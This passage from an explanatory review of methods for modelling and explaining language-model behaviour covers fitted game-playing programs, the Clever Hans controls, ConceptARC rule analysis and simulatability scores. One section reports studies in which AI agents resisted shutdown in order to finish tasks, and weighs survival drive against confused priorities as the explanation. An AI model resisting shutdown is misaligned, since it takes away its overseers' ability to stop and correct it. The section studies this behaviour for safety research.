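5. Add a bias towards repeating an earlier move.
6. Turn the results into probabilities, which are closer to random after a surprising outcome.

The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro also has 27 stored values, but it learns more from each round:

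1. Shift the stored value of the move just played towards the reward, at one rate after a win and another after a tie or loss.
2. Work out what the other two moves would have earned against the opponent's actual move, and update their values too.
3. Update a 3×3 table of how often the opponent follows each move with each other move.
4. Use that table to forecast the opponent's next move, and calculate the expected reward of each reply.
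5. Add these expected rewards to the stored values, with biases towards repeating the last move, playing the move that beats it, and playing the move that beats the opponent's last move.
6. Turn the totals into probabilities.

The 3×3 table is useful against a bot that cycles from rock to paper to scissors. Over a long game, the bot plays each move a third of the time, so a plain tally of its moves doesn't help predict the next one, and every reply has an expected reward of about 0.67 points. The table records that paper usually follows rock. If the bot plays paper 90% of the time after rock and splits the remaining 10% evenly between rock and scissors, playing scissors after rock has an expected reward of 2.65 points.

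The programs for the other language models have related structures:

| Player | Stored values | Numbers in the opponent model | Learns from moves it didn't play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the three stronger language models win more often than people because they maintain more complex models of their opponents. The table fits that conclusion but doesn't isolate the cause, because the program for people lacks the larger opponent model and also ignores what the unplayed moves would have earned. That program can still pick up sequences, since its tally gives more weight to recent moves and helps to select the stored values. It could learn that scissors is a good move after rock, but only by trying scissors, which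 would explain why people caught up with the language models but took longer. Someone would have to remove each part of the programs in turn to find out how much the opponent model contributes.

There is better evidence that people and language models differ in some way. Wang and colleagues refitted each program's parameters to the other players' choices. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 predicted one another's players almost as well as their own. The program for people predicted every language model significantly worse than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs were worse at predicting people than the program for people was. Since the parameters were refitted, the difference must lie in the programs' structure.

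### A good program need not be the mechanism

Different procedures can produce the same choices, and Wang and colleagues say their programs may not match the real causes of the behaviour. They treat the programs as hypotheses that have passed a test of prediction.

Gemini can't literally have carried a table of values from one round to the next, as the description implies, because each round was a separate query with the game so far written into the prompt. It might have worked out something equivalent each time by rereading the record, or done something quite different that depends on the record in a similar way.

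The search may also have favoured familiar ideas. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs using a published prompt for "candidate models of human behavior", and it had been trained on existing research on psychology and games. Nearly all the good programs, both for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, store values and update them from rewards. This could be because both players learn this way, or because language models usually suggest this method when asked for a theory of choice.

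### Borrowing a model designed for people

Other researchers keep the structure of a model of human behaviour fixed and fit only its parameters to language models. They can then compare parameter values between people and language models, because each parameter already has a psychological meaning.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with a model of polite speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five. The language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The polite-speech model gives each option a score:

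score = *w*₁ × informativeness + *w*₂ × kindness + *w*₃ × impression

The third term measures how well the remark conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to appear to have. Another parameter, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Options with higher scores get higher probabilities.

φ was 0.49 for people asked to be informative and 0.37 for people asked to be kind. Murthy and colleagues fitted the same model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Similar instructions moved φ in the same directions as in people, but much further. Without any instruction, letting the systems reason a little raised φ by about 0.23.

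Murthy and colleagues checked the fit by using the fitted parameters to predict held-out answers. The average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameter values drawn at random. This shows that the fitted values are informative, but it is a weak test of the model, because a model with the wrong structure could also predict better with fitted parameters than with random ones.

Some results suggest that the human structure only partly fits language models. Across instructions, the weight on informativeness changed much as it does in people, but the weights on kindness and impression did not. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the goals in their model may not best describe language models.

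### Does the fitted model reproduce the behaviour?

A stricter test is to run the fitted model on its own and see whether it behaves like the system. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with the inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when inspected and shirking otherwise. People and language models played the employee, and an algorithm played the employer.

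Sohail and colleagues fitted four models, all from research on people:

- **Fixed rate:** the employee works with a constant probability and learns nothing.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the employee favours whichever action has paid off.
- **Fictitious play:** the employee estimates how often the employer inspects, and responds to that.
- **Influence play:** the employee also allows for the effect of their own choices on the employer.

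After each round, influence play updates the estimated chance of no inspection by η × (surprise at the employer's action) + κ × (the employer's supposed surprise at the employee's action). If κ is zero, the second term disappears, leaving fictitious play.

A form of cross-validation selected influence play for people and GPT-5, and reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's chat model and GPT-4.1. No learning model beat the fixed rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Sohail and colleagues then simulated 2,000 datasets from each winning learning model. They counted a statistic as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulations came within five percentage points of the observed value.

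| Player and winning model | Rate of working, observed / simulated | Rate of switching, observed / simulated |
|---|---|---|
| People, influence play | 33.6% / 35.2% | 45.5% / 47.9% |
| GPT-5, influence play | 34.3% / 32.4% | 53.1% / 42.6% |
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning | 1.4% / 66.2% | 0.4% / 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1, reinforcement learning | 4.8% / 59.1% | 4.4% / 9.1% |

The model of people matched both their rate of working and how often they switched. The model of GPT-5 matched its rate of working but switched too rarely. The models of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 failed badly, although they had fitted better than the models they were compared with.

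Reinforcement learning was the best of the four candidate models for DeepSeek, but it did not reproduce DeepSeek's behaviour in simulations. DeepSeek's cross-validation score corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for each actual choice, compared with about 54% for people. The score is high because DeepSeek almost always shirked, so any model that sees its real history can easily predict that it will shirk again. In the simulations, the model had only its own earlier choices to go on, and it gradually drifted towards working.

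Wang and colleagues ran an easier version of this check. They replayed real games and had the program choose each move from the real history up to that point, so errors could not build up. The resulting win rates were close to the observed ones, especially against the fixed-rule bots.

In the inspection game, when Sohail and colleagues asked the language models to predict the employer's action before choosing, influence play became the best model for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and fictitious play became the best for DeepSeek. The simulations also came much closer to the real behaviour. This is perhaps unsurprising, since influence play and fictitious play both involve predicting the other player's action. The change shows that a fitted strategy describes how a language model behaves with a particular prompt.

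### Can the parameters be recovered?

Even a model that reproduces the behaviour can have meaningless parameter values. Suppose a program multiplies every reward by a "sensitivity" and then by a "decisiveness". Values of 2 and 3 give the same predictions as 3 and 2, so we couldn't determine which player is more sensitive from any amount of data.

Researchers test for this with parameter recovery. They choose some parameter values, simulate choices from the model, fit the model to those choices, and see whether they get the original values back. Sohail and colleagues report "good-to-excellent" recovery for the winning models in a second experiment, which used rock-paper-scissors. Successful recovery means the fitted values can be trusted if the model is right, but it can't show that the model is right, because the simulated choices come from the model itself.

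Automated searches need such checks even more, since they reward programs mainly for fitting well. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built two safeguards into a search for models of human choices. The first looks for parameters that rise and fall together across participants, or barely vary between them, and has a language model simplify the program if it finds any. The second rejects programs that use a player's future moves, since these can score very well without describing any strategy. It changes the data from later rounds and checks that predictions for earlier rounds stay the same.

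The safeguard about variation wouldn't transfer directly to language models because, unlike people, 50 copies of GPT-4.1 with the same prompt are nearly identical players. Sohail and colleagues found almost no variation in parameters within each group of language models. In people, a higher κ went with more switching and higher payoffs, which supports the idea that κ measures what it is supposed to, but they concluded that the same analysis could not be interpreted for the language models.

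### How the choice of candidates affects the answer

The two rock-paper-scissors studies reached different conclusions about how deeply language models reason. In all of Wang and colleagues' programs, the player predicts the opponent without considering that the opponent may be predicting the player. Sohail and colleagues found that the best model for GPT-5 reasons in several layers about what the opponent thinks the player will do. GPT-5 also scored higher as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people scored lower.

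The disagreement could come from differences between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 or between their opponents, but it could also come from the methods. Sohail and colleagues compared six models from earlier research on people. Unlike the program for Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of them includes a table of which move the opponent tends to play after each previous move. A player with such a table might beat a sophisticated but predictable opponent without any layered reasoning. Fitting that program to GPT-5's choices would directly test whether it explains them better than the six models do.

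## How are rival explanations of the same behaviour told apart?

As in the film-review classifier example, a well-chosen test can distinguish between explanations that fit the same answers. Psychologists who study animals have used such tests for over a century, and the best-known case is that of a horse called Clever Hans.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, people in Germany hailed a horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. He answered questions by tapping his hoof and appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify composers from their music. A study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

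Some observers suspected his owner, von Osten, of secretly giving him the answers. But Hans also answered correctly when von Osten was away and someone else asked the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then made two further changes. He kept the answer from the questioner, for instance by having von Osten whisper a number into the horse's ear, as Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) describes. He also fitted Hans with blinders, so that the horse couldn't see the questioner. The explanations predict different results:

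| Explanation | Owner absent | Questioner doesn't know the answer | Hans can't see the questioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans works out the answer | Right | Right | Right |
| The owner signals the answer | Wrong | Already ruled out | Already ruled out |
| Hans hears a cue from the questioner | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Hans sees a cue from the questioner | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| What happened | Right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |

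In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports 102 tests with large blinders. Hans gave the right answer 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, but only twice in 35 tests when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort from them doesn't explain the difference.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders nearly led to the wrong conclusion. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round the blinders, and Hans got 72% of those right. In the 25 tests where he definitely couldn't see the questioner, he got 24% right. Von Osten counted both groups as tests without sight, which put Hans's accuracy at about 53% and made it seem that he didn't need to see the questioner.

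Von Osten's own theory was that Hans's hearing was acute enough to pick up a question someone merely thought. When he blocked the supposed sound, Hans got 19 of 20 tests wrong, and when he let it through, Hans got all 28 right. But von Osten knew which answer his theory predicted each time. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound blocked, and he did just as well when Pfungst didn't think the question at all. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion.

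The real cue was a tiny movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst tried to confirm this order with stopwatches, but the results for von Osten were messy at first. In one series of eight tests, the stopwatches showed the horse moving before his owner every time. Controlling the movement gave better evidence. When questioners suppressed it, Hans failed, and when they made it deliberately, they could get him to tap any number they liked.

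The general method is to list simpler explanations of an impressive behaviour and then design a case in which the explanations predict different answers. This method can only eliminate explanations that someone has thought of. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a dispute that began with a 2007 study of infants. The infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. After checking some alternatives, such as a preference for upward motion, the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour.

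In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they moved the bouncing to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet from that scene instead, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants split evenly. In 2015, the original study's first author replied that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, researchers from 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for either puppet, so there may never have been an effect to explain.

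### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues that AI researchers should adopt methods from the study of animals and infants. She proposes six principles:

1. **Be aware of your own anthropomorphic biases.** A monkey that seems to be smiling happily is showing terror.
2. **Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own.** Design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
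3. **Vary the test items.** Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT models on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?". When they reordered the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse.
4. **Be curious about mechanisms.** Developmental psychologists, for example, have devised many behavioural experiments to learn how young children represent numbers.
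5. **Consider performance and competence separately.** Infants under about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists, but many later researchers think that they do know and are held back by poor memory or coordination.
6. **Analyse failures and embrace negative results.** One study found that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, which is a trace of its training to predict the next token.

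Mitchell thinks the second principle may be the most important, and that most AI researchers ignore it. It helps researchers avoid giving a system too much credit, while the fifth helps them avoid giving it too little. But a sceptic can use the second to dismiss any success as a shortcut, and an enthusiast can use the fifth to excuse any failure by blaming the test's format, so both claims need to be tested too.

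### ConceptARC: the same answer from different rules

Mitchell also co-wrote the coloured-grid study by Beger and colleagues, which applies several of these principles. It uses ConceptARC, a set of 480 tasks built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Earlier researchers had designed the tasks to be easy for people. Beger and colleagues gave the tasks to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the models' grids and stated rules with those of people who had done them.

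They sorted the stated rules into three classes. A correct-intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the designers had in mind. A correct-unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from the grid:

| Solver | Stated rule, in short | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Remove the top object and the bottom object | Correct-intended |
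| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Correct-intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two | Correct-unintended |
| o3 | Remove every shape of the smallest size | Incorrect |

Gemini's rule happened to fit all the examples, but its test grid was wrong. In the task about the middle colour, Claude's unintended rule gave the right output.

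At medium reasoning effort, with the grids written as text and no tools, o3 produced the correct grid in 77.1% of tasks, Gemini in 66.0% and Claude in 60.2%. People, who saw the grids as images, did so in 73.0%, so o3 was slightly more accurate than people.

The stated rules give a different picture. Beger and colleagues compared the models' rules in runs where the models could also write and execute Python code, which changed their accuracy a little. This table covers text inputs for the models and images for people:

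| Solver | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The figure for people is somewhat too low because nearly a fifth of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those raises it to about 9%, which is still only a third of o3's. The classification also requires judgement. When four annotators independently sorted 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

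The models sometimes stated the intended rule and then produced a wrong grid. Including those cases, we can compare how often each model got the grid right with how often it stated the intended rule:

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
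| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, accuracy overstated the competence of o3 and Gemini, but not Claude, because many of o3's and Gemini's correct grids didn't depend on the intended concept. o3 produced 99 more correct grids than Claude, but the two models stated the intended rule about equally often (275 times for o3 and 276 for Claude). Accuracy scores would therefore have been misleading for judging which model was better at finding these concepts.

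On image tasks, accuracy understated the competence of all three models. They often got the size of a grid wrong or put an object slightly in the wrong place, and so failed to carry out a rule they had stated correctly. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of the o3 responses they examined, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python helped o3 a lot, probably because o3 could use it to analyse the images with computer-vision software.

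One objection is that the comparison with people is unfair, because people might also use numerical shortcuts if they saw grids of numbers, and nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues accept the point, but say they are disputing a different claim, that high accuracy on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. Their evidence against that claim doesn't depend on what people would do with numbers.

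The rules vary between runs, which is a more serious limitation for anyone building a behavioural model. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs in only about 55% of cases, though the overall rates were stable.

### Does a stated rule show the rule used?

These conclusions assume that the rule a model states is the rule it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule accurately described the grid that came with it in 92% to 98% of the responses they examined, whether or not the grid was correct.

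This check rules out the possibility that the rules are mostly unrelated to the answers, but it can't distinguish between two rules that give the same grid. If Claude had picked the middle colour and then described its answer as the second smallest of the least frequent values, the stated rule would match the grid but be a false account of how Claude chose the colour. A model could also work out the grid first and then look for a rule that describes it. These are realistic concerns, given the evidence that a system's stated reasons can be false.

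When the output grid is wrong, a match with the stated rule is stronger evidence that the model used that rule. If Gemini's wrong grid in the task about top and bottom objects is exactly the one its odd rule would give, it is hard to see how Gemini could have reached it by using the intended rule. Researchers could test this better by building, for each stated rule, a new grid on which that rule and the intended rule give different outputs, and seeing which output the model produces.

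Changing the input can also test a suspected shortcut directly. Many unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours. Beger and colleagues therefore replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2 on two related sets of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They ran each version twice:

| Puzzles | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
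| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

If GPT-5.2 had used only the patterns of colours, the change should have made no difference. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model is overfitted to the usual encoding and may be using numerical shortcuts. The experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities. A model that never compares the sizes of the numbers could still do worse with symbols because it has seen far fewer grids written that way. Shuffling the digits, so that 7 stands for blue and 1 for orange, would keep the familiar characters and change only the numerical order of the colours. If accuracy still fell, a shortcut based on that order would be the more likely explanation.

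A follow-up by Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), *PotARCin*, treats each puzzle as a small skill and producing the output for a new grid as only one use of that skill. The benchmark tests understanding of the rule along five dimensions. It includes plausibly corrupted input and output pairs, and the model must also define the rule in a form that a computer can execute. A program is easier to check than a sentence, because researchers can run it on any number of grids and compare its outputs with the model's other answers.

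### Ten test grids instead of one

A rule that succeeds by coincidence on one test grid is unlikely to succeed on ten. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts. They used it to make 1,600 tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids, and tested several open-weight models on them.

The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. The tasks seem sound, because the researchers reviewed all of them by hand and, in 68.9% of tasks, every grid was solved by at least one model.

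So in about 70% of tasks, Qwen got some grids right and others wrong. We would expect this if it often used a rule that gives the right output only some of the time, but also if it had the right rule and applied it carelessly. A model that always had the right rule but had a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten grids right in only about 35% of tasks. If Qwen used a wrong rule, the wrong grids in a task should all follow from that rule, whereas slips should look unrelated to one another. Checking this would apply Mitchell's sixth principle.

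Mondorf and colleagues have some direct evidence for partial rules from a different kind of system, a very small network called VARC that they trained on these tasks alone. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of tasks with three examples per task and in 58.3% with 24, a higher share than any of the large models achieved. More examples rule out more of the accidental patterns that the network could learn, but they also give it more training.

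Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' activations. In Qwen, tasks that require the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tend to produce similar activations. To measure this, they compared each task with two others, one that required the same operation and one that required a different operation. The task with the same operation was closer 73.4% of the time at the layer where the effect was strongest, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they grouped tasks by ConceptARC's own concepts instead, the figure was 64.5%.

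Mondorf and colleagues then considered a rival explanation, that tasks with the same operation look alike. When they compared only tasks with visually similar grids, the figure fell by less than two points, to 71.6%. The networks may therefore be picking up real abstractions that differ from those the designers had in mind. They stress that this evidence is only correlational, since they didn't alter the activations.

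### A dispute about motive

Explanations are harder to tell apart when they concern what a system is trying to achieve. In experiments by Palisade Research, some AI agents working on maths problems did not comply with shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models, this behaviour varied widely between models and depended considerably on how the instructions were worded.

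One explanation is that the models have some kind of survival drive. Another is that they received two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The team counted a response as compliant only if the model did exactly as instructed straight away, so even a brief delay counted against it. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs:

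| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Warning in advance that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same statement, plus news that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

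OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under the clarified instructions, in 500 runs each. Whenever Gemini didn't comply in a run with a warning, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. The team concluded that the behaviour came from a mistaken view of priorities, but said that their results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation and that the environment is too noisy to measure one.

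Palisade disagrees that ambiguous instructions explain all of the resistance to shutdown. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that Palisade tried instructions saying that the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and found that clearer wording reduced the resistance but often didn't eliminate it. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97% with the stricter wording. If Grok had only been confused about priorities, the rate should have fallen sharply.

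Google DeepMind tried Palisade's instructions in its own environment and found them less effective than the ones DeepMind used. Both groups therefore agree that wording matters a great deal. Their views of the models' motives are also closer than the headlines suggest, since Palisade's paper describes models that resist shutdown to complete a task.

Other critics have proposed explanations that fit the results equally well. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goal, but not consider this important enough to override an explicit instruction. If so, the model still reasons this way when given the clearer instruction, and the same reasoning could lead to other unwanted actions that no instruction mentions. A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggests that the models behave as if they were still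 in training, with a hidden grader awarding points for completed tasks.

These explanations make the following predictions for DeepMind's two main edits:

| Explanation | Instructions put shutdown first | Task already finished |
|---|---|---|
| Survival drive strong enough to override instructions | Resists | Resists |
| Mild preference for survival | Complies | Complies |
| Confusion about priorities | Complies | Complies |
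| Avoiding shutdown as a means to finish the task, unless told otherwise | Complies | Complies |
| Imagined grader who scores the task | Complies, if the model takes the new instruction as part of the grading | Complies |
| What Gemini 2.5 Pro did | Complied | Complied |

The edits are good evidence against a strong survival drive in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least in this environment. They don't distinguish between the other four explanations.

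One problem is that the first edit was confounded, like those that CHIVE filters out. Saying that shutdown takes precedence clarifies the priorities, but it is also a more forceful order, which could suppress the behaviour whatever its cause. The DeepMind team also added a reminder about how to proceed, because Gemini sometimes misunderstood what complying involved. *Why did my model do that?* finds edits like these the most effective way to check a hypothesis about motive, but warns that it can be hard to determine what an edit changes, and recommends looking for agreement between several methods with different weaknesses. The second edit is less confounded because it removes the conflict without giving a stronger order, but it removes the reason to resist under all the task-related explanations at once.

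*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) argues that conflicting directives should be removed before the experiment starts, because otherwise an investigation tends to find the conflict instead of the motive. In the shutdown case, a useful comparison would keep the order to allow shutdown the same and vary only how much of the task remains, or whether the model's progress is saved. If the model resists shutdown because it tends to finish tasks, its compliance should change with these details. Confusion about which instruction takes priority wouldn't obviously cause any change, because the two instructions conflict just as much when one problem remains as when ten do.

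## How is it measured whether an explanation helps to predict the system?

Researchers can test an explanation of a system's answer by giving it to a predictor, a person or model that tries to forecast the system's answers to similar inputs, and counting the correct forecasts. If the explanation is right about what the answer depended on, it should help the predictor. Researchers can use the same test to compare explanations from the system itself, another model, or a tool that analyses the network.

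### The simulatability test

A typical test has five steps:

1. Give the system an input, and record its answer and an explanation of that answer.
2. Change the input.
3. Show the predictor the original input, the original answer and the changed input, and ask what the system will answer now.
4. Ask again, this time with the explanation included.
5. Give the changed input to the system and check both forecasts.

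The predictor's accuracy with the explanation measures simulatability. The difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain.

Suppose the film-review classifier labels "a good film" positive, and its explanation is that it counts approving words. Without this explanation, a predictor will probably expect "not a good film" to get a negative label, but with it, the predictor will expect a positive one. If the classifier really does count approving words, the explanation has corrected the prediction. An explanation that the classifier recognises praise would have left the wrong prediction unchanged.

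*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) traces the general idea to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, and cites Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal's 2020 work for a distinction between two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the predictor reads an explanation and forecasts the answer to the same input. In counterfactual simulation, it forecasts the answer to a changed input, as in the steps above. Chen and colleagues adapted the counterfactual version to language models in 2023, but measured accuracy only when the predictor had the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with forecasts made without the explanation. This comparison came from another 2020 paper by Hase and colleagues.

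### Explanations that give away the answer

A weakness of forward simulation is that a predictor can score perfectly just because the explanations contain the answers. Suppose the classifier explains a label by writing, "This review is positive because the director was born in May." A predictor who reads this will forecast "positive" and be right, even if the director's birthday had nothing to do with the label.

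Counterfactual simulation removes most of this problem. The predictor sees the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that merely repeats it adds nothing. But the explanation can still leak the answer to the changed input. If the original and changed inputs are two questions about the same passage, an explanation of the first answer may happen to contain the second. The explanation then helps the predictor by supplying a fact about the passage, which doesn't show whether it describes the system's strategy.

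### Normalised simulatability gain

A predictor who is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 points, while one who is right half the time can improve by 50. To allow for this, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A is the predictor's accuracy. If explanations raise it from 70% to 79%, NSG is the gain of 0.09 divided by the original error rate of 0.30, which is 0.30. In 1,000 forecasts, errors fall from 300 to 210. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every forecast correct, and a negative NSG means they caused more errors than they fixed.

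NSG is a net figure. The fall from 300 errors to 210 could mean that the explanations corrected 90 forecasts and made none wrong, or that they corrected 150 and made 60 correct ones wrong. NSG also becomes unstable when the predictor is already very accurate without explanations. Ten more correct forecasts out of 1,000 raise it by about 0.03 if the starting accuracy is 70%, but by 0.50 if it is 98%.

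### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues measured NSG for 18 models from 2025, in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Every task was a choice between two answers. Six of the seven datasets were tables, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. From these, the model had to judge, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of original and changed inputs. Five language models acted as predictors, and the accuracies are averages over the five.

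| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest NSG) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest NSG) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |

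Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger Qwen 3 models scored higher than smaller ones, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models.

We can't tell from small differences in NSG which model explains itself better. Predictors given the explanations were about equally accurate for Gemma 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemma's NSG is higher because its answers were harder to predict without explanations.

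Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times to estimate the highest NSG that anyone could achieve. The estimates were 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Average NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%, which means predictors did worse with the explanations than without them.

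### How the changed inputs decide the result

The same explanation can score well or badly depending on which changed inputs the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues identify three common mistakes.

Many earlier tests changed one feature at a time, which can't show how features work together. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease only in patients who are over 50 and have chest pain. For a 45-year-old patient without chest pain, changing either feature alone doesn't change the diagnosis. The false explanation that neither feature matters would therefore pass both tests, and fail only a test that changes both features.

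Editing inputs to test an explanation can make them unrealistic. Some methods insert random words, which are often irrelevant or make the input incoherent. Others change one feature without adjusting related ones. When Mayne and colleagues tried one such method, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later, and an executive on an entry-level salary. A model's answers to unrealistic cases may not show how it treats real ones.

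Some changed questions test world knowledge as well as the explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea 1 gram. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights and gives the weight it assigns to a pea, but the predictor also has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. The predictor might therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to the explanation, or right mainly because of general knowledge.

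To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took the changed inputs for the six tables from the same dataset as the original input. Each was a real case that differed from the original in at most two features. They also balanced the correct answers, so that the cases near a given patient included both sick and healthy people. Otherwise, a predictor might have done well just by repeating the original answer.

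In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the maximum allowed difference between cases rose from one feature to three and then five. An explanation of one answer mainly helps to predict answers in similar cases, so an NSG figure means little unless we know how similar the cases were.

NSG was also much lower on written questions about social stereotypes than on tabular data, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Both the subject and the method of editing differed, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

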